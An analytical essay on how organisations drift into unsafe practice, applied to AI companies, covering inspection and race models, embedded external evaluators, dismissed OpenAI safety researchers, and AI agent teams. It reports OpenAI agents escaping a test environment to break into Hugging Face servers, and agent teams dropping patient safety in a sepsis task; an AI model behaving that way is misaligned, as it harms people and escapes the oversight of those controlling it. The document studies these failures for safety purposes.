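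The first is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle. NASA's launch had already slipped several times. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus, and modifying the 737 was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. In AI, companies compete to release models, and governments treat the technology as a matter of national security. An evaluation that reveals a problem can delay a product. AI companies are clearly under pressure, but Barkett and colleagues also claim that people who argue for caution now carry the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. They support this claim mostly with general analyses of AI competition and give no examples of release decisions.

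False assurance from past success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Success is evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling this inference logically invalid, but it is often much weaker evidence than it feels. All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last had returned safely. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been 38%. Past success is also evidence only about similar conditions, and no earlier shuttle had launched in such cold weather. AI companies face this problem whenever they release a more capable model, because the previous model's record may not apply to it.

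Structural secrecy occurs when the division of labour and reporting up a hierarchy keep information from the people who could act on it, even if nobody hides it. At Three Mile Island, operators were used to handling small anomalies informally, so nobody collected and analysed them. Barkett and colleagues suggest that AI companies have a similar divide between safety researchers and the people who decide on releases. Their main evidence is that several researchers have resigned and publicly accused their companies of putting products first. These accounts deserve attention, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff. Some of them may also have been heard and overruled, in which case leaders had the information and weighed it differently.

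The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for which the FAA was nominally responsible, and the agency relied on trust built up over decades instead of checking. AI companies likewise write their own safety policies, carry out most of the evaluations and decide what follows from the results, though "erosion" may be the wrong word because they never had a strong regulator. There are exceptions. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and then asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. This was more than self-certification, but OpenAI chose to allow it and could presumably refuse next time.

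Most of the paper's recommendations follow from these mechanisms. Safety staff should be able to delay a release without being overridden by the managers responsible for the schedule, and should get written answers to their objections. Each new generation of models should require its own evidence of safety. Before a release, staff should imagine that it has gone badly wrong and work out what could have caused the failure. Barkett and colleagues also call for inspections and reporting systems outside the companies.

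### What would count against the theory?

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them in detail, which rarely happens without a disaster. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. To learn that, researchers would also have to study organisations that did not fail. Suppose that five of 100 organisations have a disaster, and that all five were under production pressure, but so were 80 of the other 95. Knowing that an organisation was under pressure would then raise its estimated risk of disaster only from 5% to 5.9%. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies, which found normalisation of deviance in every industry examined. But the review covered research that applied this concept, so it doesn't provide the comparison with organisations that did not fail either.

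Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had evidence of O-ring damage on a flight at 75°F (24°C) as well as on colder ones, so NASA could reasonably doubt that cold was to blame. The presidential commission later compared flights with and without damage. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F (17°C) or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. The records existed before the launch, but nobody had compared them this way.

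The theories can also explain almost any outcome. If a dangerous plant runs for 30 years without an accident, a high-reliability theorist can credit its habits, and a follower of Perrow can reply that the accident is still to come. If the plant then has an accident, the high-reliability theorist can conclude that its habits had lapsed. Normalisation of deviance has the same weakness, because its proponents can treat complaints from staff as evidence that managers ignore warnings and a lack of complaints as a possible sign that staff have stopped noticing the danger.

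Barkett and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that the resignations and repeated changes to safety policies are consistent with normalisation, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They also concede that engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, whereas it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI system is a warning at all. They reply that this makes matters worse, because people can't correct a problem they can't see. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that drift is happening. They accept that people in AI think about these dangers far more than people at NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but argue that awareness isn't enough while the structures stay the same. They admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

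Barkett and colleagues propose a test that compares the dates and content of companies' public revisions to their safety policies with other events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If deviance is becoming normal, the rules should loosen after a rival releases a strong model. A series of revisions that tightened limits after bad test results, and did not loosen them when competitors pulled ahead, would count against their argument.

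The test is a good one but needs care, because a company might relax a rule for sound reasons, such as experiments showing that a danger is smaller than expected. A rival's release can also bring new information about safety, so one event may fit both explanations. Researchers could leave less room for interpretation by having people classify each revision as stricter or looser without knowing when it was made or what competitors were doing. Barkett and colleagues have not yet carried out such a study.

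### Why culture can't be installed

A better safety culture is an obvious remedy if an organisation's norms cause the drift, but Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as one more component. They take up the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers talk about culture as though it were an operating system that someone could install. Culture develops from an organisation's history, how it distributes power and what it rewards. It affects which actions people consider legitimate, but people still have to take those actions.

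Many engineering teams appoint an official critic to look for flaws in a safety argument, which can counteract optimism. But experiments have found that a person assigned to play devil's advocate has limited influence when colleagues know that the disagreement is a formality. A critic also needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Thiokol's engineers, for example, were able to object to the Challenger launch, but it went ahead anyway.

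Silicon Valley Bank had a process that detected a serious risk, but it had no commitment to act on a result it didn't like. Its risk staff ran a stress test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and they responded by changing an assumption in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and customers withdrew their money until the bank collapsed.

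Kroll and colleagues see a more promising precedent in site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running. Engineers and managers agree in advance how much failure to tolerate. A service meant to be available 99.9% of the time has an "error budget" of about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once that is used up, the team delays new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult. An AI company could similarly decide before a test that it will stop releases if reviewers miss more than a certain share of planted dangerous actions.

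This approach removes some of the pressure to reinterpret a bad result, because people have already debated what to do. It works for online services partly because downtime costs the company money. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside the company, for example from regulation. Their paper also draws its lessons mainly from disasters, so it has the same selection problem as the work of Barkett and colleagues.

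### Can anyone measure safety culture?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors assess an AI company's culture as well as its policies. It describes a scale that runs from "pathological" organisations, which deny problems and blame people, to "generative" ones, which look for hidden weaknesses. To use this scale, auditors need a way to measure culture.

Industries such as oil and construction often use questionnaires that ask employees how far they agree with statements such as "my manager would stop a job that was unsafe". In 2010, Beus and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that workplaces with better scores tended to have fewer injuries afterwards. But injuries predicted later scores better than scores predicted later injuries, so a low score may partly reflect accidents that have already happened. The link was also weaker when researchers counted injuries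 over a longer period. Even a correlation of −0.25 between scores and injuries would mean that scores account for only about 6% of the variation in injuries.

Most of these injuries are also ordinary ones, such as falls and cuts, so a drop in their number does not necessarily mean a lower risk of disaster. The injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery had fallen before an explosion there killed 15 workers in 2005.

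In November 2004, gas escaped from a well beneath the Snorre A oil platform in the North Sea. It could have ignited and destroyed the platform, but the crew regained control and nobody died. The results of an earlier safety-culture survey had been largely favourable, but investigators afterwards described poor planning, inadequate risk assessment and staff who did not follow procedures. In a 2009 study of the case, the Norwegian researcher Stian Antonsen concluded that such surveys have little value for predicting major accidents.

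Normalisation of deviance would produce this result. People who have come to see a shortcut as normal will honestly report that they work safely, so a survey is least likely to reveal a problem that everyone shares. But Antonsen's study covers a single platform, and the investigators already knew that something had gone badly wrong when they looked for causes. They might have found similar faults on a platform where nothing had happened. The study shows that a good survey score does not guarantee safety, but it does not establish how often good scores are misleading.

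The measures now available for AI companies are further removed from daily work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on their published documents. It gives xAI 50% for risk culture, partly because the company plans to survey its employees, although the survey is about future developments in AI. It gives xAI 75% for "speak-up culture" because the company promises anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection. These scores have little construct validity as measures of culture, because they are based on what a company has promised and not on whether its employees believe the promise.

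Researchers can also record what people do instead of what they say. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten AI safety papers. Nine discussed their own limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person did all the classifying, and with only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Within a company, researchers could count how many safety objections got a written answer, or how many releases were delayed because of an objection. Outsiders seldom have access to such records, and a company that knows about the count could learn to game it.

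### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Without such records, outsiders depend on the few internal conflicts that become public. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager.

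OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not give specific reasons in public. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

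The researchers' accounts are more detailed. Korbak said he was told, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied, "Talking to METR was my job." The stated reason for firing Wang was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it even though she asked it to when she no longer needed the access. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

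Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) that they had kept to the working norms of the time. They denied leaking information to the press about how well OpenAI could monitor its latest model. They also feared that their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use it to justify giving outside auditors less access.

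Barkett and colleagues' theory easily fits the researchers' account. A company under commercial pressure removes people who worked with an independent investigator, and those who remain learn to be careful about what they pass on. But the theory would also fit OpenAI's account. If the written rules restricted what staff could share, but staff regularly shared more and nothing bad happened, sharing too much would have become normal. People who did it would sincerely say they had kept to the norms of the time, and the dismissals would be an attempt, perhaps a clumsy one, to restore the rule.

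Both accounts could also be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively, against people whose work it finds inconvenient. To judge this, an outsider would need to see the policy as it stood before the events, what each researcher did, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same. Employers often keep such details confidential, for good and bad reasons, and dismissed employees have their own reasons to present events favourably.

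Later events may help a little in judging the researchers' fears. These would look better founded if METR and other evaluators lost access, and less so if access continued or widened. The number of safety concerns that employees raise would be harder to interpret, because a fall after October 2026 could mean that staff had become afraid to speak or that they had less to report.

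## Incentives and shared responsibility

The engineers in Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster mostly believed the shuttle was safe to fly. Economists usually study a different case, in which people know what they ought to do but would gain by doing something else. In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent), whose interests differ from the principal's or who knows things the principal doesn't. The agent can be an employee, a company or an AI system.

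LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, lists three gaps in what the principal knows. Suppose the principal is the public and the agent is an AI company that has promised to test its models. Moral hazard arises when the public can't see whether the company ran the tests. Adverse selection arises earlier, when customers choosing between companies can't tell which ones are careful. Under non-verifiability, an employee may know that the company skipped a test but be unable to prove it in court. In this theory, conflicting interests cause trouble only when combined with such gaps, because a principal who knew everything could write a contract that rewarded only the right behaviour.

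LaCroix thinks AI systems are different, because a badly specified objective can cause trouble even without such a gap. LaCroix's reason is that these systems have only the values that people program into them, and nobody can specify an objective completely. This argument applies better to hand-written objectives than to training from human feedback, in which a system can acquire aims that nobody chose.

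### An inspection game

Inspections can reduce moral hazard, but inspectors have their own costs. Suppose a company gains 2 by skipping a safety step and loses 10 if an inspector catches it. A check costs the inspector 1 and prevents a loss of 20 if the company has skipped the step. Each cell below gives the company's result and then the inspector's.

| | Company takes the step | Company skips the step |
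|---|---|---|
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | 2, −20 |
| Inspector checks | 0, −1 | −8, −1 |

If the company always took the step, the inspector would save money by not checking, and the company could then start skipping the step. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, both must act unpredictably. When the inspector checks a share p of cases, skipping the step gains the company 2 − 10p on average, which is zero at p = 20%. When the company skips the step in a share q of cases, a check averts an average loss of 20q, which equals the cost of the check at q = 5%. The inspector therefore checks 20% of cases, and the company skips the step in 5%.

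If the penalty doubles to 20, the inspector has to check only 10% of cases to make the company indifferent. The violation rate stays at 5% because it depends on the inspector's costs and benefits, which haven't changed. Undetected violations rise from 4% of cases to 4.5%. Halving the cost of a check would cut violations to 2.5%. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this odd result in 1989 and argued that many claims about deterrence leave out how the police respond.

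The result depends on the inspector deciding afresh each time whether to check. An inspector who could credibly promise to check 21% of cases would stop the violations, because the company would then lose 0.1 on average by skipping the step. The inspector would lose 0.21 per case, compared with 1 in equilibrium, where checks account for 0.2 of the loss and undetected violations for 0.8. With the penalty at 20, a promise to check 11% of cases would be enough, so higher penalties do help an inspector who can make such a promise. The promise is hard to keep after several years in which no check has found anything.

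Laboratory experiments support only half of the prediction. Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker (2009) ran two experiments in which participants played offenders and inspectors. When punishments were higher, inspectors checked less, as the theory predicts, but offenders also committed fewer offences. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001) found a similar discrepancy in a game with the same structure. They quadrupled what one player could win from one of two options. In equilibrium, that player should still choose it half the time, but the share of players who chose it rose from 48% to 96%.

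The noisy-rationality model, which developers use to interpret human feedback, can explain this pattern. Suppose the company and the inspector both choose by that formula, with β = 1, and each correctly anticipates how often the other will err. The company then skips the step in 4.9% of cases, and the inspector checks 50%. Doubling the penalty reduces these figures to 1.2% and 32%. The numbers depend on β, but both rates fall at any finite value of β above zero. Penalties can therefore still deter violations in the inspection game, but a regulator should expect inspections to decline after penalties rise, unless the number of inspections is fixed in advance.

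### A race between developers

Competing companies have a further reason to skip safety steps. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which assumes that the first team to build a very powerful AI system wins everything. Each team has a skill c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its s is the probability that its system doesn't cause a disaster.

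A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one. Here e stands for the enmity between teams. At e = 1, teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If each of n teams knows only its own skill, it chooses

s = c / (1 + e × (n − 1)),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With e = 1, a team with a skill of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5 against one rival and 0.2 against four.

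The table gives the probability of disaster when e = 1 and skill ranges from 0 to 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

As one might expect, the risk rises with enmity between teams and with the number of teams. More surprisingly, information can also raise it. Two teams that know nothing about their skills take every precaution, because cutting corners would improve their chances of winning too little to justify the added danger. When both know both teams' skills, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and if the lead is small, its system will probably cause a disaster.

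Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If skill ranges from 0 to 10 and each team knows only its own, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. The best of five teams is more likely than the best of two to be skilled enough to win without cutting corners.

Later work on the model has been mostly theoretical. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager analysed a more general version of it and found that information about rivals can lower the risk under some conditions. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that customers, courts and regulators also give companies reasons to be careful, which the race model leaves out. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could encourage governments and companies to behave as if they were in one.

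The model also has each team choose its safety level once, without negotiating. Real companies can watch each other over years and make their promises conditional on what others do. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access and called on its competitors to do the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a matching pledge. Pledges are easy to make, but the race model cannot represent a rival that becomes more cautious in response to another team's caution.

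### What tabletop exercises can show

In a tabletop exercise, people play companies and governments in an invented crisis, and facilitators decide the results of their choices. Players can negotiate, bluff, misunderstand each other or propose something the organisers hadn't considered. The economist Thomas Schelling valued such games because they can raise possibilities that people would never think of on their own.

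Intelligence Rising is a well-known AI exercise in which teams play AI companies and governments over several simulated years. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) reported that facilitators of 43 games had observed that races often destabilised the simulated world, international agreements emerged but proved fragile, and cybersecurity was important.

We can't estimate the likelihood of a real race from these observations. If 30 of the 43 games had ended in a dangerous race, that would not make the real probability 70%, because the same designers wrote the rules that determine how much a team gains by moving fast. Many people who sign up for such a game also already worry about AI races. A player acting as a head of state faces no voters and can sacrifice a company without losing money.

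Exercises can support firmer conclusions when researchers run many of them and randomly assign groups to different conditions. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran a simulated nuclear crisis with several hundred players, varying whether teams had a cyber weapon against their rival's nuclear command system and whether their own system was vulnerable. Differences between the groups then show how these conditions affected the players, though experienced officials might react differently.

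A single game can still reveal a gap in a plan. If a company's managers play through an incident with a misbehaving model and spend an hour working out who is allowed to shut it down, they have learned that their real company hasn't made this clear. They can fix that without knowing how likely the incident is.

### When everyone could act

In the inspection game, someone has the job of checking, but often several people could act on a danger, and each may expect another to do so. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané placed students in separate rooms, connected by an intercom, for what they thought was a discussion about college life. One of the other speakers, actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person could hear it and 31% of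 those who believed four others could.

Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. The students couldn't see how anyone else reacted, so they weren't copying other people's calm. In another of their experiments, smoke entered a waiting room where participants could see each other. Of the people waiting alone, 75% reported the smoke, but someone reported it in only 38% of groups of three. If group members had each acted as people did alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups. People in the groups may have taken the others' inaction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

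Even if people are less willing to act when others are present, a group may be no less likely to act than one person alone. If five bystanders each had a 31% chance of helping and decided independently, someone would help 84% of the time, almost exactly as often as a bystander who was alone. In practice, groups can do better. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that someone intervened in nine out of ten. Intervention was more likely when more people were present.

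The seizure experiment suggests that a company with five reviewers who could each halt a model may be no safer than a company with one. tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI feature built by five teams, each of which finishes its part on time while nobody checks whether the whole feature still works. Unlike the participants in the seizure experiment, each team has its own task.

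### Teams of AI agents

A similar pattern appears when the team members are AI agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that agents that each behave acceptably can behave worse as a group. To find out why, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same task either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same version of Anthropic's Claude.

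In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brought the average to $1,445. So the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

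Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with the next two models and 5 or less with the two weakest. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

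To look for diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether any tried to fix the problem. In the sepsis task, Mythos Preview did these things less often in teams of nine agents than when it worked alone. Across all models, a single agent's safety score was about 24 points higher than a team's. After the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the difference was 4 points and no longer significant.

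This is fairly good evidence for the sepsis task, but it is a statistical association, and the AI model that read the transcripts already knew how well each program had performed. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The most effective approach was for the manager to write down safety requirements for the whole program and make one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file. This combination brought teams back to the level of single agents for all models on the sepsis task, and for all but one on the news task. The safety lead alone helped less consistently. A group chat did not reliably help, nor did having agents review each other's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety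 was also not enough.

The agents in these teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams in which each agent serves a different user with a single agent that serves everyone. In one task, each user was a researcher, and they shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team achieved 30%, even though its members could message each other. The single agent also did better at fitting urgent patients into a full clinic calendar, sharing a group order and merging software changes before a deadline.

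Under the shared budget, participation fell as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything dropped from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The total number of active agents also fell, from between two and three to between one and two. But the larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so size may not be the only cause.

Adding a lead helped the Claude teams with the shared budget but barely helped with group orders, where agents often placed the order before reading a message about what someone wanted. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. In the clinic, some patients' details came in over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's agents failed such a patient, an agent eventually had all the facts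 but the patient still did not get an appointment in time. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%. Designers should therefore find out why a particular team fails before appointing a lead.

### Explanation or resemblance?

Darley and Latané changed only how many other people a student believed were listening, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues also gave agents in teams narrower tasks and showed them less of the whole. An agent told to write one part of a program may leave the rest alone because it follows instructions closely, which is usually what its developers want. This resembles the division of labour at NASA at least as much as it resembles a student hoping that someone else will call for help.

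The human theory also refers to feelings, such as guilt that lessens when people share it. Nobody has shown that AI agents have such feelings. They could produce the same pattern because they learned from human writing in which people leave things to their colleagues, or because training rewarded them for keeping to the assigned task. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give one agent the entire sepsis task and tell it that four other agents are also checking the result. If it then tested less, the number of others would matter in itself, as it did for the students. If it tested just as much, the narrow tasks would be the more likely cause.

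Other research suggests that findings about people may not carry over to AI agents. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and AI agents chose between roads after the same warning and responded in opposite ways. One possible explanation in the paper is that copies of a single model apply similar rules to a forecast about other drivers, so they all react alike. Similar dependence between checkers could also explain why mutual review did so little in the agent teams. For now, diffusion of responsibility is a useful description of what AI teams do and a source of remedies to test. The safety lead works in some settings, but designers can't predict where it will fail without knowing why it works.

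### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is too late, since incidents such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face began much earlier in development. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR and compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic.

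| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models and selected internal tests for six weeks, with more on request |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | None, apart from computing costs and workspace |
| Can the company block a report? | No, but it can require redactions | No, but it can request redactions, and results on internal-only models must stay private |
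| Can the evaluator say how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the restrictions with Altman's promise of "employee level" access. The dismissed safety researchers had feared that OpenAI would give outside auditors less access, but METR's new agreement with the company is some evidence against this.

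The principal-agent model raises the question of whom the evaluators work for. They report to the public, but the company decides whether they can continue. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent, because Anthropic can revoke its access and because, as METR discloses, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but access is also valuable to an organisation that exists to evaluate advanced models. If the need for access affects its judgement, its reports are likely to be milder when an agreement is about to expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms, so that companies can't use the terms to shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and the companies they audit. OpenAI's protocols include such waiting periods.

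METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but contradicted Anthropic by finding it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left this finding out. This is a single case, however, and METR supported the company's main conclusion.

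In the inspection game, redactions reduce the expected penalty. Suppose the company loses 10 only when a violation becomes public, and redactions conceal half of the violations that evaluators find. The expected loss per discovery is then 5, so evaluators would have to check 40% of cases instead of 20% to make skipping a step unprofitable, and they may not have the staff to do so. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. Evaluators who are always present are closer to the inspector who promises a fixed rate of checks, but in this case the company decides how long they stay.

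Anthropic said in October that it could demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers know that evidence is missing but can't judge whether it supports METR's conclusions.

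The race model partly supports Anthropic's redactions, which the company said were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. In the model, teams that know more about each other's abilities take less care. By this reasoning, evaluators should publish what they learn about a company's safeguards but not how fast its models are improving. METR did nearly the opposite when it assessed the pace of progress and published an estimate that the pace had roughly doubled. But people outside the companies may need to know the pace to decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

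Some of OpenAI's terms also affect what evaluators can learn informally. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research as saying it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The confirmation rule protects the company from rumours, but an employee who mentions a skipped test prompts a formal request that managers will see. A dismissed researcher says he lost his job over how he talked to METR, so employees may prefer to say nothing.

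All of this assumes that evaluators would recognise a violation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers talk of auditing premature because companies rarely make clearly verifiable claims about safety, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Without an agreed standard, two honest evaluators with full access could reach opposite conclusions.

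Diffusion of responsibility is a greater concern at OpenAI, which gave each of its four assessors a separate subject. For example, Apollo looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and Transluce examines the company's own alignment tests. If a danger doesn't clearly belong to one subject, each assessor could reasonably leave it to another, as the coders in the sepsis task did. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which has had the authority to delay releases since 2024. This makes the committee the closest equivalent to a safety lead. But the lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment could change any file while the team was working, whereas the committee will receive Transluce's report after the six weeks end.

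## Language models as stand-ins for people

Testing whether reviewers, debate judges or committees catch dangerous mistakes takes many trials with people, which are slow and costly. For the COVID-19 debates in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find 68 judges, and each session took about 11 minutes. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting that a new protocol raises judges' accuracy from 60% to 65% needs about 1,470 judgements under each protocol. Testing ten protocols would take about 14,700 judgements, or about 2,700 hours at 11 minutes each.

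Language models work much faster than people. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people but more than 75,000 by AI judges. Researchers would therefore like to use simulated participants, which are language models prompted or trained to answer as a person would in a study. This saves time only if the results hold for people.

### Ways to build a simulated participant

The cheapest way to simulate a person is to give an ordinary language model a persona, such as a 60-year-old from a small town who doubts that masks work, and ask how this person would answer. Researchers can also replace the short description with a long interview. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that simulated 1,000 people from interviews. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their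 own answers when asked again. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers two weeks later, a simulation that matches 68% of the answers gets a score of 68 / 80, or 85%.

Another approach is to train a model on records of what people did in experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur this way, starting from Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model. The training data, Psych-101, contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

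Debate researchers often use a weaker model as the judge without asking it to imitate anyone. The gap between the weak and strong models represents the gap between a person and a more capable AI system. But a weaker model may still know far more than a layperson. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before reading a debate, compared with 41% for people. Part of this difference comes from recruitment, which ensured that about half of the people started with a false belief about the topic. Still, a debate can do little to improve a judge that is already right 85% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 79% after the debate, though the drop was not statistically significant.

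Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy before the debate was then 52%, much closer to that of people. But this average combined two very different groups. After the debate, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% among those with the false one. A model that keeps a belief it was told to hold may simply be following instructions. Results also varied between models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under false beliefs rising from 4% to 20%.

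### The right direction but the wrong size

Cui and colleagues repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with simulated participants. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes, for example that debate makes judges more accurate. An interaction is when that difference depends on another factor, for example that debate helps people with mainstream views more than sceptics. Designers of oversight often need to know about interactions, such as which reviewers a tool helps and whether it still helps when they are tired.

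Simulations also show effects that the original studies did not find. According to Hullman and colleagues, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in the human studies were significant in Cui and colleagues' simulations, depending on the model. If a model produces significant results for 81% of real effects and 83% of absent ones, a significant result from it is no evidence that an effect exists. The problem is probably less severe than this, because some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect.

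One likely reason is that simulated participants differ from each other less than people do. Suppose a new interface raises reviewers' ratings by 2 points, and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 10. The effect is 0.2 standard deviations, which is small. If the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 4, the same 2 points are 0.5 standard deviations, and a much smaller sample is enough for a statistically significant result.

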